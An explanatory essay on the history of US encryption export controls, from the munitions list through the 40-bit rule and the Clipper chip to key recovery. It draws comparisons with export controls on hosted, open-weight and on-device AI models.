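# What the history of encryption export controls teaches about governing open-weight and on-device AI

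## Export control, encryption and AI models: the basics

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1949 to 2000 the United States and its allies restricted the export of strong encryption, first as a military technology and later, with growing difficulty, as part of ordinary commercial software. In January 2000 the US government gave up most of the restrictions. Since 2022 it has applied export controls to artificial intelligence. These have covered the chips that train and run AI models, some of the models themselves (on paper, for four months of 2025), and, for eighteen days in June 2026, access to two models that the American company Anthropic runs on its own servers.

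Encryption software and AI models are similar enough that the history of encryption controls is worth studying. Banks, hospitals and armies use both, and both can be sent across a border as a file. They differ in what makes them strong and in what it takes to run them, which affects how much a government can control each.

### Licences and the two lists

An export licence is government permission, usually with conditions, to send a controlled item to a given foreign country, company or person. Under the American rules of the 1990s, an exporter of military items had to write limits on use and resale into the contract with the foreign buyer, according to the US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The limits were meant to prevent diversion, the passing of an item from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. A buyer who broke them risked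 prosecution in US courts, a ban on further purchases and a suit for breach of contract. The Council thought these remedies cumbersome and slow, though it noted that the government did use them.

Which rules apply depends on which of two lists an item is on. The State Department runs the munitions list, for military items. The Commerce Department runs the dual-use list, for items with both civilian and military uses. The Council set out how the two differed in 1996:

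| | Munitions list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Its inherently military character, whatever the buyer wants it for | Its measured performance |
| Approval before export | Generally a licence for each export | Generally not needed |
| Time allowed for a decision | As long as officials need | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion |
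| Foreign availability (whether buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere) | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
| Periodic review of listed items | No | Yes |
| Review of decisions by a judge | No | Yes |

The rules in the left-hand column could be ruinous for a company selling software. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) gives two reasons. A licence took weeks or months, often longer than a customer allowed for buying even a large computer system. The application also had to name the final customer, whom a manufacturer selling through layers of resellers often did not know. The rule on foreign availability mattered just as much. An official who judged a munitions export unwise could block it even if the buyer would get the same thing from a European firm, in which case an American company lost the sale and the refusal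 protected nothing.

Encryption started on the munitions list because after the Second World War almost nobody but governments bought it. It stayed there long after that changed. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) still listed any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The narrow exceptions included cash machines and programs that only checked a password or confirmed that nobody had altered a message.

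A company could ask the State Department to rule that a product belonged on the dual-use list instead, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. The benefit was large because the government then reviewed the product once rather than reviewing each sale. But it was hard to decide where to draw the line. Diffie and Landau compared the problem to sorting guns by calibre, where small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not. Encryption has no such break, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message. Officials still drew a line by strength, and from 1992 they made it easy to export mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits.

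### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" covers much more than shipping goods abroad. Under the 1992 munitions rules, it included sending an article out of the country "in any manner" and disclosing technical data to a foreign person "whether in the United States or abroad". Technical data included blueprints, instructions and software, but not general principles commonly taught in universities. The rules had a separate category, public domain, for information that anyone could buy in a bookshop or read in a public library.

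Today's dual-use rules work in much the same way. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. Releasing object code, the version a computer executes, is not a deemed export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, even a conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the technology. So if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats it as an export to India. The rule does not apply to Indian engineers who are permanent residents of the United States.

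Under BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, posting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach also counts as an export, unless the poster takes adequate precautions. For some products, those include blocking the internet addresses of foreign governments and making each downloader accept the export rules. The definition now covers far less than its wording suggests. According to BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, openly published encryption source code falls outside the regulations once the publisher has sent an email notice, and free mass-market apps do so after a one-time classification.

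None of this settles whether a person abroad who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was based on the assumption that such access could need a licence. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the order's legal basis novel and uncertain, because the user sees only the model's answers and never the model itself.

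### Keys and key length

In the older kind of encryption, sender and receiver share a secret key, which is a long number. A program uses the key to scramble the message, and the receiver's program uses the same key to unscramble it. Only the key has to stay secret, so the method can be public.

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) compared a good encryption system to a well-made combination lock, which a burglar who cannot hear the mechanism can open only by trying one combination after another. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker has to try half of them on average to find the right one. Each added bit therefore doubles the work, and going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

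The group worked out what that meant at the prices of late 1995. A programmable chip costing about $400, mounted on a card for an ordinary computer, could test 30 million keys a second and would find a 40-bit key in five hours. Carrying the same speed through to longer keys gives:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search with one such chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5 hours |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 38 years |
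| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 650 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²³ years |

Attackers can split the search among as many machines as they can pay for, so the time it takes depends on their budget. With $10,000 worth of these chips, finding a 56-bit key would take a year and a half. The group estimated that an intelligence agency spending $300 million on custom chips would need 12 seconds. It also assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a key loses one bit's worth of protection every 18 months, so a legal limit fixed at one key length permits weaker and weaker protection.

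Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, and Blaze and colleagues concluded that it was simplest and cheapest to use strong encryption for everything. Software companies therefore had no technical reason to ship 40-bit products. If a company sold a weak version alongside a strong one, the export rules were the likely reason.

These figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut. Cryptographers consider that assumption rash, so many recommend keys at least twice as long as the arithmetic requires. A long key also doesn't protect anything outside the message. The National Research Council pointed out that a determined adversary might break into the computer that holds the unencrypted text, or bribe its operator.

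Public-key encryption lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced it in the open literature in 1976. One key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it, so the recipient can publish the first and keep the second secret. Internet commerce depends on public-key encryption, usually to manage the shared keys that encrypt most of the data. Its keys must be at least ten times as long as shared keys to give the same protection.

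### Model weights and the three forms of release

The AI models discussed here each have billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The weights and the model's design, or architecture, together make up the whole working model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the weights "the actual technology item itself". Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

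Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run that produces a model's weights. It is the nearest thing AI has to key length, because a regulator can write it into a rule as a number. The January 2025 rule on the weights of certain closed models set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A single processor doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, which is why developers use many thousands of them at once. Compute is a looser measure of strength than key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search, but two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability. Strong encryption also costs almost nothing to make, while a strong model is very expensive to train and cheap to copy.

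Models reach their users in three main ways, though developers also use intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights to selected researchers only.

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off an account, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A government can still withdraw access only with this form of release, because it can give an order to the company that holds the only working copies. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers within hours of an export order because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The models could return only after a second government decision, which Miller (2026) reported on June 30 in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable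 5 export restrictions*.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for the rarer cases in which the developer also publishes the training code and data. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer has none of the control over it that a host would have. The new owner can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safeguards, pass it on, or quantize it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, all without the developer knowing. Governments can still put pressure on the websites that distribute weights, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies those platforms and the businesses that build on the models as the main remaining points of control. Pressure on the websites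 may slow new downloads, but it does not affect the copies people already have.

Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended a system of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reasonably concludes that a small hospital could download such a model but would still be far from able to use it. Encryption software had no such hardware barrier, because any computer that could run the weak version of a program could also run the strong one.

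On-device models remove that obstacle. They are small enough to run on a phone or laptop without a server, and many are reduced versions of larger open-weight models. Others come built into a phone's software, and the manufacturer may be able to delete those in an update, much as a host could. If the owner has downloaded a model and keeps it offline, a government has no server to shut down and no large purchase of chips to license.

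### What the encryption controls were for

Strong encryption is now widespread, but whether the export controls on it failed depends on what officials wanted from them. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council identified two purposes.

The first was to delay, rather than prevent, the spread of strong encryption and its use around the world. Senior intelligence officials accepted that signals intelligence, the gathering of information from intercepted communications, would become less effective in the long run as encryption spread. By this measure, a control that gave the agencies ten useful years succeeded even if it later collapsed. Judging a control this way requires knowing how long the delay lasted, which users it affected, and whether those were the people whose messages the agencies wanted to read. The Council itself observed that major powers used encryption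 they had developed themselves, which American export rules could not restrict.

The second purpose was to let the US government monitor and influence commercial products. Any American company that wanted to sell encryption abroad had to ask permission, and its application showed officials in detail what its product could do. The government's decisions then shaped what reached the world market. This could work even where the first aim did not, since a company that weakened a product to win approval had changed it for every foreign customer. But it depended on companies having to apply. For openly published encryption source code today, the government receives an email notice and has no decision to make.

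## 1949 to 1991: encryption leaves government hands

For about forty years the controls met little resistance, mainly because few people outside government wanted encryption equipment. After the Second World War, a few companies made it and sold it mostly to governments that could not build their own. Even the United States had licensed its wartime field cipher machine from Hagelin, a European firm.

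The size of the American economy also helped make the controls effective. Diffie and Landau put the US share of the world economy just after the war at a little more than half. The country also still had the officials and procedures it had used for rationing, censorship and economic warfare. When Washington refused an export, it therefore cut off much of the world's supply. In 1950 these refusals cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers to lose.

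Allied governments closed some of the gaps through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 it coordinated the export rules of the United States, most of western Europe and, later, Japan and Australia, so that a buyer turned away by one member could not simply go to another. Its main purpose was to keep militarily useful goods from non-members, especially the Soviet bloc, but many products also needed burdensome approval to move between members.

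It is hard to say how much the controls contributed to this success. Foley (2019) writes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that nobody really noticed them until cryptography became part of computer networks. Figures in Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) put American exports of cipher devices at only $800,000 as late as 1978, rising to $1.8 million the next year. When few people want to buy a product, a ban on exporting it will look effective even if it would fail under greater demand.

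### A public standard and public keys

That demand came from computers, which need cryptography to verify each other's identity because they can't rely on recognising a voice, as people on a telephone can. By 1982 American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer.

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal purchasing, asked for an encryption method to protect computer data. IBM submitted one, and in 1977 the Bureau issued a version of it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The Bureau wanted private companies to use DES too, so it published the whole method, and programmers anywhere could read how a good cipher worked.

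The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's original version used 128-bit keys and the standard used 56-bit keys, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on declassified NSA documents, reports that the agency pressed IBM for 48 bits and settled for 56. Some of the agency's other changes appear to have strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency had wanted encryption good enough to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to break it.

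Public-key encryption solved a different problem, the delivery of keys. With shared keys, every pair of users needs its own key, so *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. A hundred people need 4,950 and ten thousand need almost 50 million, and someone has to deliver each one safely in advance. Couriers can do this for an army but not for the general public. In the scheme that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, each user needs only one pair of keys and can list the public half in a directory. In April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. *Scientific American* described RSA that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

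Government cryptographers had discovered public-key cryptography earlier. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* dates the idea to a 1970 report by James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a version of RSA to a 1973 report by his colleague Clifford Cocks. The British government did not disclose this work until 1997. Secrecy gave the agencies a lead of a few years, until outsiders with no access to classified material had the same ideas.

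### The NSA and the researchers

The dispute became public in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that cryptography papers at its conference at Cornell University that autumn could break the arms export law. The programme included work by Hellman and two of his Stanford students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

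Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publication was legal. The lawyer promised that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but warned that Hellman himself could still go to prison. He also advised against letting the students speak, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On October 10 Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood on the stage with him. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

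The legal threat was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms rules were "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint", meaning an official ban imposed before publication, on the cryptographic ideas of private scientists. But the opinion was internal and bound nobody, as Pierce notes, and in August 1982 three government departments used the threat of the same rules to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The cryptographers may have owed their success as much to favourable newspaper coverage as to the Constitution.

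**Patents.** The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency a firmer legal basis by requiring the Patent Office to issue a secrecy order on a patent application whenever a defence agency asks for one. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The order did not include reasons, an end date or any indication of how to appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler.

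After protests, the government lifted the order on Davida in June and the one on the scrambler in October. Inman called Davida's case a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself, choosing to err on the side of national security when his reviewers disagreed with one another. The Act applied only to people who sought a patent, so it could not stop researchers from publishing without applying for one.

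**Grants.** The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much academic research. In 1975 one of its grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, but the foundation's lawyers found no such law. In 1977 the foundation agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, though an NSF official refused to accept reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had already reviewed and approved a proposal from Rivest, who used the grant to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal's wording was too general for the agency to spot the threat.

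In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and the next day Inman called to say the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The foundation gave him the grant that December, on condition that he submit any potentially classifiable results and delay publishing for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording and negotiated a milder version for Rivest.

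**Legislation.** Inman wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no government connection. Lawyers call such information "born classified". In a public speech in January 1979 he proposed restrictions on a "central core" of cryptologic information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a judge and compensation for those who lost money. According to the NSA's history, his bill was "dead on arrival" in Congress, which did not want to give the Pentagon more power over trade.

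### Voluntary review

Inman then turned to persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of the academics sought a security clearance, so they had to trust the agency's account of the danger. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, records that the group voted 7–1 in May to consider a system of prior restraint, leaving open whether it would be desirable.

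The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge the need for secrecy. It recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to accept the result of the review or the appeal.

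Davida alone dissented. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and he doubted that anyone could separate theory from application in this field. He told Congress that microprocessors made it possible to turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. But the Commerce Department, considering technology in general, had found in a 1980 report to Congress that publication alone was usually a poor way to transfer it, because readers still had to absorb the knowledge and build the product.

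Both views are reasonable, because a cipher is a short procedure that a competent programmer can write from a description. AI training methods are closer to the Commerce Department's general case, since a reader of a paper on training still needs chips, data and money. Published weights are different, because the costly work is already done.

Accounts of the scheme's results conflict:

| Source | What it reports |
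|---|---|
| Foley | 25 papers submitted by March 1982, without mishap |
| Wallerstein | About 46 papers handled by later in 1982; the NSA raised concerns about two, and the parties settled both |
| Pierce | A failure, "all but officially ignored" by researchers |
| National Research Council | Still in effect in 1996; few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research |
| Corrigan-Gibbs | In use for about a decade, until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied |

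Pierce probably overstates the case. The field then produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so 46 was about half a year's output. A voluntary scheme that nobody formally ended could remain nominally in effect long after most authors had stopped using it. But the scheme withheld very little. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the agency and to outside colleagues on the same day, so any objection would have come after copies were circulating. The two most important papers of the period, on public keys and RSA, appeared before the scheme existed.

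### The relaxations of 1983 to 1990

Companies, however, needed a separate State Department licence for every export of a cryptographic product until 1983. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) lists the changes that followed.

In 1983 the department introduced distribution licences, which let a company ship repeatedly to many users under a single approval. The foreign distributor took over the record-keeping and the duty to enforce limits on use and destination. This eased the problem of naming every final customer in advance.

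In 1987 the government began moving products that used cryptography for purposes other than secrecy to the dual-use list, one product at a time. In 1990 it amended the arms rules to move all of them. That year it also began to consider, case by case, whether to move mass-market software that kept data secret.

Products that only authenticate were the first to be exempted because exempting them barely affected intelligence gathering. To authenticate a payment order, the sender's machine uses a secret key to compute a short check value from the message and attaches it. The receiver's machine repeats the calculation, and if the two values differ, someone has altered the order. The order can travel in plain text, so an eavesdropper can still read it. Because many ciphers can both authenticate and conceal, the exemption covered only products limited to checking users, controlling access and detecting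 changes.

The rules were looser for banks. Products designed solely for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength. By 1996 the government also generally licensed banks, stockbrokers and insurers, including foreign-owned ones, to use strong encryption for their other messages to one another. This served the government's own interests, since Wallerstein describes a concern that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with financial data, in which case too much secrecy about cryptography would damage national security. A machine that handles only payments is also of little use for hiding a military order. Hospitals and ordinary companies had no comparable exemption, though their records could be just as sensitive.

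### From knowledge to deployment

Diffie and Landau argue that the government soon saw that it could not control research and publication but could still control deployment, or which products people used. Professors could publish without permission, but companies needed a licence to sell abroad, where a typical American computer company made more than half its sales by the 1990s. Security had to be designed in from the start, so a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Selling one also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting less than the best. Many companies therefore sold the exportable version everywhere, so the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States.

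Export rules could more easily discourage companies from offering encryption because most buyers were not yet asking for it. Inman recalled that governments and businesses abroad adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than it had projected. Diffie and Landau likewise concede that American customers did not want security enough to pay for a separate product.

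Control over products had limits as well. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote classified hardware instead. Banks had invested heavily in DES, and their alarm helped persuade Congress to make the Bureau of Standards responsible for civilian standards in 1987. The Bureau, by then renamed, recertified DES in 1988. Foreign companies could also build DES products from the published description, as Foley points out, while American firms waited for licences. The policy depended on American companies dominating the computer market and on people getting strong encryption from companies. The second condition no longer held after 1991, when the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email.

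## 1992 to 1998: a limit set by key length

Philip Zimmermann could give PGP away without permission, but companies that sold encryption software abroad needed it, and in 1992 they accepted a limit based on key length. On July 17 the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed that companies could easily export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA compromised after Representative Mel Levine of California introduced a bill to lift export controls on all commercially available encryption programs. The agreement also let industry officials meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser limits.

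### The 40-bit rule

The software had to encrypt with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers that RSA Data Security owned and treated as trade secrets. The other conditions listed by the National Research Council closed off ways around the 40-bit limit. A program containing both ciphers could not encrypt the same data with one and then the other, since double encryption might have made a message harder to break than a 40-bit key would. The software also had to prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption. The public key used to deliver the 40-bit message key could be at most 512 bits long. This kept the delivery step weak too, because anyone who worked out the recipient's private key could read every message key sent to that recipient.

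Each product then had to pass a "vector test". The State Department sent the company sample data and a random key, and the company encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result. If the result matched the department's own answer, the product moved automatically to the dual-use list. The test could confirm that a program ran the approved cipher correctly, but not whether it contained anything else. The department published these conditions in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, rather than in the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

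The National Research Council looked for a specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and could not find one. It thought the number most likely resulted from political compromises among everyone involved.

The 40-bit limit was an awkward compromise for both sides. Diffie and Landau point out that 40 bits could not protect a company's product plans for as long as they needed to stay secret. But the NSA had reason to dislike the limit too, because it was based on the work needed to read one message, and the agency also needed to sort millions of them. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and even weak encryption, applied to a few percent of the world's traffic, would have interfered badly with that selection.

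The 1992 deal aroused suspicion. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break these ciphers. Many people outside government also reasoned that the NSA must be able to easily read anything it allowed to be exported. The National Research Council recognized that if people take permission to export a product as proof that it is weak, the government and its critics can never agree on any limit.

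Companies still needed a munitions license to export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, and officials sometimes based licensing decisions on reasons too secret to share with the applicant. Most companies therefore had good reason to limit their keys to 40 bits.

### Breaking 40 bits

A machine that tests 830,000 keys a second needs about 15 days to try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and on average it finds the right one in half that time.

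People outside government soon did this in public. In the summer of 1995, a challenger posted a record of an order sent through Netscape's web browser in its "secure" mode, with an invented name and address. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search for the key. He found it in 8 days, after trying a little more than half of the possibilities. Another team had found it two hours earlier.

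In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, an MIT undergraduate, also broke 40-bit RC4, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested 830,000 keys a second, the rate used above. Golombek (1996), in *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, relayed a press release in which the computer's maker put the cost at $584 a key. The maker divided the computer's price by the number of days in a three-year life, then multiplied by the average search time of 7.7 days.

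Netscape had said that reading one session would take at least $10,000 of computing time. Blaze and colleagues put the cost at eight cents, using the $400 programmable chip described earlier. The estimates are for the same 40-bit key but assume different equipment. At $10,000 a key, a thief would lose money stealing a shopper's credit card number this way, so Netscape had a fair point that easier methods existed, but at eight cents the theft would be profitable.

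### Two versions of the same browser

None of these attacks affected the boxed version of Netscape's browser sold in the United States. That version supported keys of up to 128 bits, as well as triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys. Netscape limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because people abroad could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient, so they ended up with weak encryption even though the export rules placed no limit on what Netscape could sell them.

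Microsoft designed Windows NT 4 so that customers could swap one encryption module for another, and shipped it worldwide with a 40-bit module. Americans could install a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many not to bother.

Programming a second version cost relatively little. Most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products for years, and it grew with the number of computer systems the product had to run on. Americans with strong software lost its protection when they wrote to someone abroad who had only the weak kind, because both ends have to use the same cipher. The FBI itself told the Council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

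Banks continued to get better treatment, as they had since the 1980s. Later exported browsers from Netscape and Microsoft contained 128-bit encryption that was off by default, so the control now limited which websites could use strong encryption rather than whether the browser included it. The browser first offered a website only weak ciphers, and the site replied with its certificate, an electronic document that proves who runs a site. If the certificate carried a special mark, the browser restarted the exchange and offered 128-bit encryption. Microsoft called this Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called its version International Step-Up.

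At first only financial organisations could obtain the special certificates. In 1999 online merchants, health care organisations and insurers became eligible too. Until then, a customer abroad could reach a bank with 128-bit protection but use the same browser to send medical details to a clinic with only 40-bit protection. The strong encryption code was already on foreign computers, but the government restricted which websites could turn it on. Software makers left the weak options in place for years afterwards, and researchers were still finding ways to exploit them in 2015.

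### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration wanted a more lasting arrangement than a limit on key length. It believed the government could do nothing and lose many of its wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. It chose the third option through key escrow, which keeps a copy of the decryption key where the government can obtain it.

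AT&T planned to sell a telephone device that encrypted calls with DES, and officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze's photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, recounts that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement and that the government promised to buy a significant number of the phones if AT&T used it. The White House announced the government's plan in April 1993.

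As the National Research Council describes it, the system worked in these steps:

1. The factory gave each chip its own permanent secret key. The government split that key in two and stored one part at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury.
2. For each call, the chip encrypted the conversation with a temporary key, using a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, Skipjack.
3. The chip also transmitted the temporary key, locked with its permanent key, together with its serial number. It encrypted this whole package with a "family key" that all the chips shared.
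4. Police tapping the line used the family key to read the serial number. They took the number and a court order to the two departments, collected both parts of the permanent key, and used it to recover the temporary key and listen.

An 80-bit key has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possible values as a DES key, so Clipper offered far more protection than DES against a criminal or a business rival. Most telephone calls had no encryption, so the Council accepted that wide use of the chip would have made them more private. But Clipper had a deliberate weakness that strong encryption without escrow did not, and users had to trust that nobody would misuse the stored keys.

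ASIS International's *Decoding Encryption Policy* (2014) gives the main objections. Outsiders could not examine the cipher because the government had classified it. The system needed special hardware, which was no use to a company that sold software. The government also held a key to every chip. Blaze's caption adds a fourth objection, that each phone cost more than $1,000.

During the comment period, 300 letters opposed the standard and two supported it, according to the publisher's description of Diffie and Landau's book *Privacy on the Line* on Skoob. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994. The FBI bought 9,000 devices, according to the same description. AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 phones in the series by early 1996, and some of those did not contain the Clipper chip.

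Clipper was also voluntary, and the government had openly announced how it could listen, so a criminal who paid attention would buy something else. The Council considered purchases by foreign governments highly unlikely. The administration hoped that Clipper would become so common that alternatives would struggle to sell, but that required ordinary buyers to want it first. The government itself was a customer for escrow, with the NSA seeking 750,000 computer cards with the same feature, mainly for a Defense Department messaging system.

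### More bits in return for keys

In August 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits on the same easy terms as 40-bit software, provided the keys were "properly escrowed". The offer addressed two of the complaints about Clipper, since it allowed published ciphers and required no special chip.

In exchange, the draft criteria of November 1995 required that the program encrypt nothing until the user had deposited the key with an agent approved by the US government, or by a foreign government that had a formal agreement with the United States. The program could exchange encrypted messages only with other products that met the criteria, and it could not encrypt the same data more than once. Even with the keys in escrow, the 64-bit limit on key length applied.

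Software companies did not object to spare keys in general. Banks had for years bought systems that let them recover old encrypted files, and several companies already sold products that let an employer read a former employee's files. The banks and employers kept the spare key themselves or chose who held it. They had much less use for a government-approved agent with keys to messages in transit, and at the government's workshops industry speakers complained that existing recovery products did not meet the criteria. In early 1996 the government's offer was still only a proposal.

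By the end of that year the administration had replaced it. Officials now used the term "key recovery" because, as Diffie and Landau note, "key escrow" had acquired a bad name. Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* describes the new rules as of December 1996, which gave the Justice Department and the FBI a part in licensing decisions for the first time. Products with approved key recovery could be exported without a licence at any key length. Meanwhile, a company could export ordinary 56-bit products if it persuaded the Commerce Department that it was moving towards products with approved key recovery. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* adds that the company had to commit to carrying out its recovery plan within two years.

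Promising a product was easier than finishing one, and some companies did file plans. But overseas buyers had little reason to prefer a program whose messages the US government could arrange to read, particularly when free programs like PGP used longer keys and had no such feature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, privacy groups and industry in the US objected to the government having any say in who could hold the keys, and lobbied Congress for looser controls. The rules were supposed to run through 1997 and 1998, but in September 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without the condition.

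| Date | Key length | Condition for easy export | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | RC2 or RC4 in mass-market software | Same |
| 1993 | 80 bits | Clipper chip, with the government holding the keys | 1.1 trillion times |
| 1995 (proposed) | 64 bits | Keys deposited with an approved agent | 17 million times |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | Commitment to build key recovery | 65,536 times |
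| December 1996 | Any | Key recovery already in the product | No limit |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | One technical review | 65,536 times |

The last step covered every destination except seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

### Breaking 56 bits

The government allowed the export of 56-bit encryption two months after a small group showed how cheaply it could be broken. Twyman's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, if each test took as long as before. Officials relied on calculations of this kind. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. Crowell answered that a message encrypted with a 64-bit key would take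 7,000 years. That year, thousands of volunteers had pooled their computers over the internet and found a DES key in about five months, and officials cited this as evidence that the attack was impractical.

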